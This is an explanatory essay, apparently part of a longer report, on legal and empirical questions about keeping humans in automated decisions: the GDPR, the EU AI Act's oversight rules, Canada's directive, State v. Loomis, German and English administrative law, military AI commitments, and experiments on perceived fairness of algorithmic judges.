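The Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl would move further away from the right in Article 22. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he considers the reasons people have given for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He says in the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss* that a human in the loop may be a good start but often won't work, because it does not necessarily protect people from bias or error.

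The right can fail because organisations evade it or because it would do little good even if they complied. Organisations can evade it with token reviews, and regulators can respond with stricter tests and fines. The Uber fine suggests that they sometimes do, although it came more than three years after the events and gave the drivers no hearing before the software suspended them. Compliance may not improve accuracy, because a conscientious reviewer can still make an accurate system's results worse. It does seem to protect dignity in some cases. A few minutes of an official's attention may mean little to a benefits claimant, but a defendant who speaks to a judge before sentencing has a chance to be heard by the person deciding his sentence, which no audit could give him.

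Adams-Prassl wants the law to protect human agency by other means, with people involved before, after and above the loop. In a benefits office, claimants could help choose the averaging rule before the system goes into use, someone could hear their challenges afterwards, and an authority could have the power to suspend the whole system, without any of them needing to sign the refusal letter.

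## Legal duties to keep humans in control

A benefits office can have a legal duty to keep a person involved in its decisions even if no claimant asks for one. Article 22 of the GDPR mainly protects the person a decision is about, but other rules regulate the firm that builds a system, the organisation that uses it or the official who signs its output. If machines stopped making mistakes, some of these rules would have little purpose, but others would matter just as much. Which rules would still matter depends on what lawmakers want the person involved in the decision to do, and they seldom explain this.

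### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind for the human. They don't claim the list is complete, and one person often has several roles at once. They also point out that some roles have nothing to do with making a system more accurate. The last column of the table shows how that point applies to a machine that decides correctly.

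| Role | What the person does | Does the role lose its point if the machine is accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes mistakes, allows for unusual circumstances and counters bias | Yes, if "accurate" covers all three |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system in an emergency | Not entirely, because an accurate system can still break down |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | No |
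| Dignitary | Shows respect for the decision subject | No |
| Accountability | Answers for the result or bears the liability | Partly, because there is less to blame anyone for |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Mostly |
| Friction | Slows the system down | No |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | No |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | No |

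An accurate system removes the need for human correction only if "accurate" means that its results are right even in unusual cases and are also just. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion. The estimate is right for nearly everyone but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood, so a doctor has to adjust it. A system's results may also match its data and still reflect an injustice in society. A benefits system that is 98% accurate by the income rule could still need a person to adjust for unusual cases and correct injustices.

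The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand how the machine reached it but doesn't need to be able to change it, and someone who is there only to absorb blame needs no power. So if a machine is accurate, several of the remaining reasons for involving a person don't justify giving that person the final say. Accountability is an exception. Crootof and colleagues think a person can fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

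A human involved in an automated decision could protect the dignity of the person affected in two ways. On one view, her presence is itself a mark of respect. Crootof and colleagues prefer the view that she matters because she lets the person affected add context or contest the result. She would need some power over the result to do that job honestly.

Some roles for humans, such as slowing a process down (friction roles) or preserving jobs (warm-body roles), may have little to do with the person the decision is about. A regulator could require a person to approve every trade to slow down high-speed trading, even if the trading software never made an error. A law that kept drivers in automated lorries would protect their jobs but might cause more accidents. Crootof and colleagues warn that professions often defend their jobs by claiming to catch mistakes. That defence fails once the machine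 makes fewer mistakes than they do, and the profession has to argue openly that the jobs are worth keeping.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, and AI that lenders use to assess creditworthiness. Article 14 deals with human oversight. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, firms that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must enable overseers to:

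- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose human overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

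Article 14 lets an overseer reject outputs but doesn't generally require anyone to approve each one. The exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. If a high-risk system refused the claimant without anyone opening her file, Article 14 would not by itself make the refusal unlawful, as long as someone could have intervened. She would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR instead.

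The stated purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Crootof and colleagues interpreted the same aim in the draft Act as partly about correcting errors and partly about protecting dignity. They found it odd to protect dignity with methods borrowed from product safety.

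The powers in Article 14 are much better suited to correcting mistakes than to showing respect for the people affected. An overseer can reverse a wrong output, but having that power, or a stop button, shows no particular respect to a claimant who never meets her. Article 14 doesn't require her to hear the claimant or explain anything to them. Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right to an explanation.

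Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce their risks. Accuracy would remove much of the reason for this requirement, but the Act has no exemption for accurate systems. A good record could reduce how much oversight the law requires, because oversight has to be proportionate to a system's risks, its autonomy and where it is used. A provider whose system had passed years of audits could argue for occasional checks instead of constant ones.

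The Act may not apply to the program that only compares an income with a limit. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so the program probably isn't an "AI system" in the legal sense. Software that had learned from past cases how to treat irregular wages probably would be one.

The duty concerning automation bias is hard to apply when the system is accurate. If a caseworker accepts nearly everything the system proposes, a regulator can't tell from that alone whether she is careless or has good reason to trust it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for placing the duty mainly on providers, because this does too little to address over-reliance caused by design and context. For instance, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the benefits office decides how long a caseworker has for each file.

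Other regulators have been much more specific. Crootof and colleagues describe American railway rules that require designers to put urgent information in the centre of an operator's field of view and use no more than seven colours on a display. These rules help people notice danger and act on it. A comparable rule for the justificatory role might require a benefits system to show an official which payslips it counted and how it averaged them, so that she could explain a refusal truthfully.

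### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. It was due to apply to many of them in August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The member states gave the delay final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, sets the new dates.

Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as judging benefit claims. It will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they chose these dates because the technical standards that providers need were late, as were the national bodies that will assess and supervise the systems.

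A system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Suppose a benefits office and a private lender both install high-risk systems in November 2027 and don't change the designs. The office must meet Article 14 by August 2030, but the lender might never have to.

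### Canada's reserved decisions

Canada's rule for federal departments is simpler and, for serious decisions, stricter. The Treasury Board of Canada, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for the federal government, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people outside government, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. Level I covers decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are brief and reversible. Level IV covers very serious decisions with irreversible effects.

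At Levels I and II, a system may decide without a person's direct involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. These requirements apply even if a department shows that the system decides better than its staff.

Accuracy can still matter indirectly. The questionnaire gives a system an impact score, with Level III starting just above 50%, and awards points for precautions such as testing and consultation. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, the system's impact score is reduced by 15%. This reduction moves a system that scored 55% down to Level II, where it can decide alone, but a system that scored 90% still needs a person to decide, however good the precautions were.

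The directive ranks decisions partly by how hard it is to undo their effects. This part of the ranking seems meant to allow mistakes to be corrected, since a correct decision doesn't need to be reversed, however permanent it is. But the seriousness of a decision also matters for dignity, because people may want a person to decide whether they can stay in the country even if they don't mind a machine renewing a fishing licence. The directive's stated aims include reducing risks and making decisions more accurate, consistent and interpretable. A department with a nearly perfect system could therefore argue that the rule defeats part of its own purpose, but it would have to persuade the Treasury Board to change the rule.

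A Canadian department could plausibly place the refusal of an income-based benefit at Level II, since it can pay arrears if it later finds a mistake. An automated system could then refuse the claimant on its own. At Level III, an official would have to make the decision, though she might only sign what the system proposed. Crootof and colleagues cite Ben Green's catalogue of the ways such reviewers fail, so the rule reliably makes a named person responsible for the decision but does not ensure that she uses her own judgement.

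### A risk score that may not settle the sentence

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a court tried to stop a machine's output from becoming the decision. Wisconsin prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS risk scores, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

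Loomis appealed. He said he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate because the company kept its method secret. He also argued that he was entitled to an individual sentence, not one based on how groups behave, and objected that the tool took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a risk score, but not to treat it as the deciding factor in whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge who uses the score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court called the tool "merely one tool available to a court" (quoted by Crootof and colleagues). It also required reports containing such scores to warn judges about the tool's limits.

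A better tool would make several of those warnings unnecessary, namely that the method is secret, that no validation study on offenders in Wisconsin has been completed, and that research suggests such tools may rate too many minority offenders as dangerous. The point about groups would also matter less if the tool could predict what each defendant would do.

The court also warned that COMPAS was designed to help prison and probation services with treatment and supervision, not to set sentences, and this warning would apply even if the tool were accurate. A sentence also has to reflect how serious the crime was, which even a perfect forecast of reoffending leaves out. Crootof and colleagues suggest that even if a sentencing tool predicted reoffending better than a judge, the need to justify the sentence and respect the defendant might be reasons to keep the judge central to sentencing.

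It is hard to say when a score is determinative. Suppose a judge would give a man four years without the score but gives him six after seeing it. The score added two years, but if the judge can point to the man's record and the seriousness of his crime, and those would also support six years, her reasons pass the court's test. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. That helped the sentence stand, but it also meant that the scores had made no difference. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača that found the warnings had limited effects.

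### Officials with a chain back to the voters

Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that under German constitutional law an act of government should have both substantive and personal legitimacy, and that both should come from the people. Substantive legitimacy comes from a decision of the legislature, and officials need a statute before they can interfere with anyone's freedom or property. Personal legitimacy comes from how officials are appointed. Voters elect Parliament, Parliament puts a government in office, and officials take up their posts with that government's consent.

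For a German claimant, the chain might run from the voters through parliament and a minister to the head of the benefits office, who appointed the caseworker. An outsider would not be part of this chain, even if they decided every claim perfectly. Of the rules considered here, this one comes closest to the philosophical claim that knowing best doesn't give someone the right to decide.

Accuracy can still be a reason for an exception. Engel notes that the state may let private bodies exercise public power if it explicitly justifies doing so, and he gives superior expertise as a possible justification. A software firm's record of accuracy could therefore help a legislature defend a decision to use the firm, but the legislature would still have to make that decision.

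The chain doesn't require an official to decide every case. Engel points out that traffic lights replaced police officers long ago. A driver who stops at a red light is obeying the authority that installed it, whose officials decided in advance for everyone who would use the junction. Similarly, section 31a of the tenth book of the German Social Code lets an authority issue some benefit decisions entirely by machine, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person supplies and that the automatic process would miss.

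Section 35a of Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows fully automated decisions only if a law authorises them and they involve neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A decision that applies a fixed income limit could qualify, but one that assesses "genuine need" would not, even if the automated results were correct, because the rule concerns who may exercise discretion.

The chain is harder to trace when the software comes with built-in values. Engel describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues gave four language models moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four chose to divert a runaway trolley more often than human participants did. Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a footbridge or give up a patient who would otherwise survive, but the other three were willing. When the researchers then told the models which moral theory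 to follow, Gemini adapted readily, while Llama barely changed.

Engel warns legislators who use such models to prepare laws not to expect them to be neutral. The same problem could affect officials who apply a vague law. If a caseworker asks a model whether the fruit picker is in genuine need, its answer may depend on values that a company's staff trained into it. Parliament has not chosen those values, and no minister appointed the staff. The caseworker is validly appointed, but if she adopts the answer without forming a view, the most important judgement in the case comes from outside the chain.

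### What an official must find out before signing

English courts expect an official to be properly informed, though they have no special test for an official's background in cases like this. The duty is called the Tameside duty, after a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, which reached Britain's highest court in 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had to select pupils for them before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the selection could not work in the time available, and ordered the council to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selection.

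Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the council was acting unreasonably, not just whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them, and the court ruled against him.

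Samiul Huq argues that the duty of reasonable inquiry also applies to officials who act on an AI system's recommendation. When the recommendation materially influences the decision, he thinks they should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson takes a similar view of local councils, warning that a council may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where important inputs came from or how good they are.

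The duty to gather enough information before deciding is not especially demanding. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what to investigate. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. The administrative law scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the more its reliability matters and the less reasonable it is for the official to know nothing about it.

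An office can breach this duty even if every output is right, which is not true of a duty to correct mistakes. The Eastford director's untested system happened to be right, but she still acted unlawfully if no reasonable office would have used such a system to make decisions about people's benefits.

A claimant who was correctly refused would still gain little from suing the director. Since 2015, English courts have generally had to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. The director's failure matters more to an auditor or a council committee, which can act on it without finding a claimant who lost money.

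A well-tested system makes the duty easy to meet, because an office with a recent independent audit already has most of what it needs to know about reliability. A caseworker shouldn't have to repeat the audit before signing a letter. Whether the system is suitable is a separate question, as the fruit picker's case shows. The Court of Appeal held in 2019 that the more discretion an authority has, the more important it is that it has the relevant information. An official with no choice about the income limit therefore needs to inquire less than one who can choose to make hardship payments.

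English public law still allows automation. Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, accepted in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, that AI could make countless public-sector tasks better, faster and cheaper. The Tameside duty lets officials rely on a good machine if they have found out how well it works and which tasks it suits.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Crootof and colleagues remark that an incoming missile has no right to have a person decide whether to shoot it down. If an automatic defence system is accurate, people are needed mainly to switch it off when something goes wrong. Heyns argues that a killing by machine can violate a person's dignity even when the killing is correct. If he is right, weapons that target people are different, but governments have agreed to much less than he wanted.

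States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. One is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to a machine. This principle would apply equally to accurate and faulty weapons. Another is that the way people and machines work together should ensure that weapons are used lawfully, which is closer to giving people the job of correcting errors. Neither principle requires a person to approve every target.

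The principles are a written agreement, but they are not a treaty and are not legally binding. In 2023 states asked their expert group to work out the elements of a possible instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it should be binding. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. Such a resolution shows broad political support, but it doesn't oblige armies to keep humans in control.

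Governments also disagree about how much control to require. Many want "meaningful human control", while the United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording of a Defense Department directive reissued in 2023. Under that directive, designers must enable commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. Like Article 14, it concerns what people are able to do. A commander could comply by judging an attack beforehand and letting the weapon choose among the targets.

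At a meeting in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China each published an account of the commitment, but the leaders didn't sign a treaty.

The meeting between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced less in writing. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In the Chinese government's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that isn't limited to weapons. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was the most specific, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human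 control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Bessent's remark also does not define "involved". Requiring a person to approve each shot would prevent a ship's crew from letting its guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, which may leave only seconds to react. But if switching the guns on counts as involvement, a commander could also count as involved in every killing by an autonomous weapon that she launched hours earlier.

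## What people say they accept

A government may keep people in charge of accurate machines because it expects the public to reject machines that decide alone. Surveys and experiments can test that expectation, but people who object to a machine may assume that it makes more mistakes than a person. To find out whether they would still object to an accurate machine, researchers have to tell participants that the machine is as accurate as a person, and then check whether they believe it.

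### Fair treatment and unwelcome decisions

People sometimes accept a decision they dislike because they think the authorities reached it fairly. In 1984, the American psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and he surveyed 804 of them again a year later. Residents who felt that officials had treated them fairly thought better of those officials, even if the result had gone against them. They were also more inclined to think they ought to obey the law. Researchers use the term procedural justice for fairness in how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the decision itself. Engel even says that the most important source of compliance with almost any legal rule is people's sense of how officials and courts have treated them.

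The claimant might therefore take the refusal better from an official who had heard her out. Tyler's survey can't show that she would take it worse from a machine, because the residents described dealings with people. The survey also leaves some doubt about cause and effect, since someone who already respects the courts may remember them as fairer than they were. Questioning people twice reduces that doubt but doesn't remove it.

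In three experiments published in 2018 as *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Reuben Binns and colleagues showed participants automated decisions on matters such as loans and insurance, with different styles of explanation. Participants judged these decisions by much the same standards of justice as they would apply to human ones. Some objected that a decision was arbitrary or undignified, or that it generalised about people. No style of explanation was best overall, and the style mattered mainly to participants who could compare several. Binns and colleagues varied the explanations but not the accuracy of the decisions, so a participant who complained about generalising might have been worried about mistakes.

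### A judge and an algorithm, both highly accurate

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, came much closer to isolating the preference. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one story about John Smith, aged 25, who loses in every version. He fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, is denied bail on a drugs charge, or gets the longest possible sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm decides, and the stories describe both as highly competent. In the bail version, for example, each can predict whether a defendant will flee or reoffend "to a very high degree of accuracy".

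The stories also differed in whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. When the algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. When the reasoning could be followed, the decision used a flowchart that let John work out how much each factor had counted. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

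| Change to the story | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the first experiment, people did not appear to mind the algorithm more when John's freedom was at stake than when he wanted his money back. This is surprising because most philosophical arguments for human judges are strongest for prison sentences.

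In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised fairness ratings by about 0.58 points, as much as the gap between the algorithm and a human judge. Participants rated an algorithm with both about as fair as a human with neither. A benefits office whose officials never meet claimants or explain their decisions might therefore seem no less fair if it switched to an automated system that provides both. But the same improvements raised the ratings of human judges by about as much, so a human who listens and explains is still rated fairer than an algorithm with the same features.

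Participants did not fully believe what they read in the story about accuracy. When asked how often the decision-maker was right, they gave lower estimates for the algorithm than for the human. Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in fairness each of several beliefs accounted for. The belief that the algorithm was less accurate accounted for 29%, and the belief that it considered the facts less thoroughly for 27%. The belief that it failed to understand John's perspective accounted for 12%, and his lack of a voice for only 2%.

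Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap is mostly about the quality of the decision and could close, or even reverse, as machines prove reliable. Their figures also allow a less optimistic conclusion, because if participants had thought machines and humans equally accurate, the estimated gap would have shrunk only from 0.59 to 0.42, leaving about 70% of it. How much of that would survive depends partly on why people care about thoroughness. Someone who doubts that an algorithm considered all the facts may worry about a wrong result, or may think that John deserved more careful attention whatever the result.

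These percentages are less certain than the gap itself. Chen and colleagues assigned the judges at random, but they could only ask participants about their beliefs. Disliking the idea of a robot judge might have led participants to rate it as less accurate, rather than the other way round. The stories also described average accuracy without saying whether the decision about John was correct. Participants could accept that the algorithm was usually right and still think it was wrong about him, so the experiments don't test a case like the claimant's.

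### Why people avoid algorithms

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers over algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe point out in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) that the term covers different situations. Choosing the person appears to be a serious mistake if the algorithm does better, may or may not be a mistake if nobody knows which does better, and is probably sensible if the person does better.

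Sunstein and Gaffe emphasise five causes, and good evidence of accuracy should weaken three of them, at least among people who trust the evidence. The three are that people may believe experts know things an algorithm can't use, may not understand why algorithms perform well, and forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's.

People also want control over their own lives, which is why some drivers ignore a navigation app and some investors pick their own shares. They might still want this control however accurate automated decisions became. But this doesn't explain much about why a claimant would want an official to decide her claim, since she doesn't decide it herself either way.

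The last cause is a moral or emotional reaction against letting an algorithm judge, for instance in decisions about bail or medical treatment. It is the closest of the five to the arguments about dignity and reasons. But people may be reacting to a real wrong or just to something unfamiliar, and a survey that measures only the strength of the reaction can't show which.

Some people show the opposite tendency, which researchers call algorithm appreciation, and Sunstein and Gaffe note that it can also be a mistake. Engel reports that early research found pronounced aversion, while newer studies find that attitudes depend on context and that a system's design can change them.

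### A human who hardly looks

The newest experiments add an option that the John Smith stories left out, in which a human sees an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants again rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human, but the gap disappeared when a human had the final say. According to a seminar notice, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, and found that a minimal review was enough to close the gap.

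Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. Participants rated AI judges as less fair, both in procedure and in how they treated people, but rated human judges who worked with AI much like human judges alone.

It is unclear what purpose participants thought the human served. A judge who barely reads the file can't correct many errors, listen to the defendant, or stand behind the ruling in Tasioulas's sense. Participants may have wanted somebody to be answerable, which a brief review could provide. They may also have assumed that a judge with the power to intervene would notice anything badly wrong, which is a belief about accuracy rather than about who ought to decide.

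These studies offer little evidence that the public has become more accepting of machine judges. Americans rated them as less fair in 2020 and 2021, and so did participants in both studies published in 2026. But the studies used different stories and different people, and some of the experiments may be older than their publication dates suggest. Measuring a trend would require asking comparable groups the same questions every few years.

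### Twelve British judges

Judges know judicial work better than survey participants do, though they also have an interest in keeping it. For *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held three one-hour focus groups with 12 serving judges in the United Kingdom. Five sat on the Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in the County Court.

The judges were most willing to delegate work that surrounds a decision, such as summarising bundles of documents, finding precedents, granting extensions of time and rewriting a judgment for a child to read. One judge would let AI set out the facts in an appeal, where a lower court has already established them. AI might also recommend sentences or settlement amounts.

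Some judges were prepared to let AI decide simple disputes over small sums. One contrasted a £500 argument about a second-hand car with a case in which someone could go to prison or lose their children. Another pointed out that the civil courts receive about 1.5 million small money claims a year, most of which never reach a judge. One judge thought human involvement made sentencing for minor offences worse, because the result depended on each judge's preferences.

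The judges wanted people to keep making the central evaluative judgement in a case, especially when the state imprisons someone or takes children into care. Trial judges also wanted to keep finding the facts, and Supreme Court judges wanted to keep writing their own judgments and discussing cases with one another.

Several of the judges' reasons would weaken if AI were accurate enough. They doubted that it could tell which witness was lying. Some had caught it inventing cases or stating the opposite of what a court had decided, but their experience was with tools available by early 2025. One judge defended large panels by saying that five judges are more likely to be right than one, which is also an argument about accuracy.

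Some reasons for keeping human judges would remain even if AI made better decisions. One judge, talking about taking children from their families, imagined society concluding that a human decision was a matter of human rights. "It doesn't matter whether the AI would do it better," the judge said. Other judges spoke of the catharsis of a trial, where the losing side can feel that it had a fair hearing and move on even if it disagrees with the result. This resembles what Tyler found in Chicago, but it is a judge's impression of litigants, and the John Smith experiments suggest that a hearing before a machine also makes a decision seem fairer.

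In a later chapter, *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen reported two more comments from the same transcripts. One judge objected that a system working by prediction is "just not reasoning and thinking" in the way that judging requires, which is close to Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view. Another feared that dull work would put good lawyers off becoming judges, since High Court judges usually take a large pay cut on appointment.

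Twelve judges are too few to represent a whole profession, but Solovey and colleagues cite a representative survey of Portuguese judges with a similar result. Those judges were wary of robot judges but keen on AI clerks. One of the British judges expected opinion to change if people spent 15 years letting AI make other decisions, and called it "a moving picture". If that is right, some of today's resistance comes from unfamiliarity.

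### Paying for a say

When the judges talk about catharsis, they imply that people value having a say even if they lose. In *Outcomes or participation*, Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023) tested how much people would pay for a say. Their 98 participants, mostly students in Trento in Italy, earned 100 units of laboratory currency by moving sliders. They owed 30 units in tax but knew nobody would check whether they paid. The tax went to one or more of ten public bodies, including the Red Cross, a local hospital, the army and the tax authority. Participants marked the bodies they would be happy to fund.

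By default, the experimenters chose one body at random to receive the tax. Participants could bid to have their tax allocated according to the group's preferences instead, under one of three rules: the most popular body received everything, the top three shared the money, or each body received a share in proportion to its support.

Participants offered an average of 4.3 to 4.9 units to escape the random choice. They also paid more tax when the group's preferences counted: 8.2 of the 30 units when the winner took everything and 11.5 when the bodies shared in proportion, compared with 4.3 under the random choice.

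Engel and colleagues conclude that people mainly wanted a say as a way to send their money where they wanted it to go, so this result may not show a strong taste for democracy. Each participant had also guessed which three bodies would be most popular. According to the estimates, someone who was happy to fund none of those three would offer about 1 unit for a say, while someone happy to fund all three would offer about 5.

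They also report a small effect of participation itself, because people still paid more tax under the three rules than under the random choice after the researchers controlled for how well each person's preferences matched the group's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person's match was the same under the random choice as under the other rules, so controlling for it could not change the comparison. The estimates with and without the control are identical to three decimal places.

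A more informative calculation implies that even someone who objected to all ten bodies would pay between 4 and 5.5 units more under the three rules than under the random choice. But almost everyone was happy to fund the Red Cross or the hospital, so this is a guess about people who were barely represented in the experiment. Such people might also think it silly to choose at random between a hospital and the army. To isolate the value of having a say, an experiment would have to let only some people vote and give voters and non-voters the same result.

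Engel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sveinung Arnesen told some participants that they had a say in whether money went to charity or to one of them by lottery, then assigned the result at random. How acceptable participants found the decision depended only on whether they liked the result. But in a study of school classes by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, pupils rated a procedure as fairest when everyone took part directly. People may sincerely call a procedure fair and still care more about the result they get.

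Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* describes a trial of participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how a government spends money. It reports a lasting rise in participants' belief that the government was legitimate, but no overall change in whether they paid their taxes. Tax compliance rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among others.

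If people want a say mostly for the results, a claimant gains little from having one when an accurate system applies a fixed limit to her correct income. She gains more from a say in where parliament sets the limit, and the fruit picker gains more from a say in how the office averages earnings, because they could still change those results. However, the argument that democratic authority requires equal influence doesn't depend on whether people enjoy having it, so a voter who finds elections tedious still has a complaint if someone takes away her vote.

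### Approval and the right to decide

Perceived legitimacy does not give anyone the right to decide. A software firm with no legal power over claims would still lack that right if a poll found nine in ten claimants content for it to decide. An office would likewise keep its authority if most claimants wrongly believed that its properly authorised software was biased. A poll also cannot replace an election, because a researcher chooses whom to ask, what to tell them and which answers to offer.

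Public opinion still gives governments reasons to change an automated system or explain it better. Chen and colleagues warned in 2022 that people who think robot courts are unfair may be less willing to obey the law. A system that frightens or humiliates claimants also harms them, even if its decisions are right. These may also be reasons to bring back officials, depending on what claimants object to and how many errors the officials would make.

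Trying to raise approval can make matters worse. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. A court could close the gap in perceived fairness by hiring judges to glance at each recommendation, without improving the decisions or giving defendants any more of a hearing.

An average can also hide objections from particular groups. Giving a human the final say closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. All of them were judging invented cases, and Sunstein and Gaffe leave open how well such answers predict what people do in real life. To learn whether defendants accept its procedure, a court would have to ask them, including those who had lost.

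## Experiments on machine accuracy and human review

A judge who barely glances at an algorithm's recommendation may satisfy the public without improving the decision. Whether human review improves decisions depends on how often the machine is right and how well people can tell its mistakes from its correct outputs. The benefits office's 98% accuracy figure has so far been an assumption, but researchers have tested language models on cases that judges had decided in earlier experiments, and have measured how a machine's results change when doctors can overrule it.

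### Federal judges and language models

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had 31 American federal judges decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The judges received versions that varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and did not mention the defendant's character.

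Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students who took part in the experiment had decided the same way. Posner and Saran told the model to consider sympathy and also asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but neither prompt made it decide as the judges had. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

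This appeal can't show which side was more often correct, because a court may have good reasons to depart from a weak precedent. A second experiment came closer to having a known right answer. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in a car accident case. Courts following an older rule apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while those following a newer standard apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which leaves more to the judge. The experiment varied whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, how the accident and the parties were connected to Kansas and Nebraska, and which party was more sympathetic.

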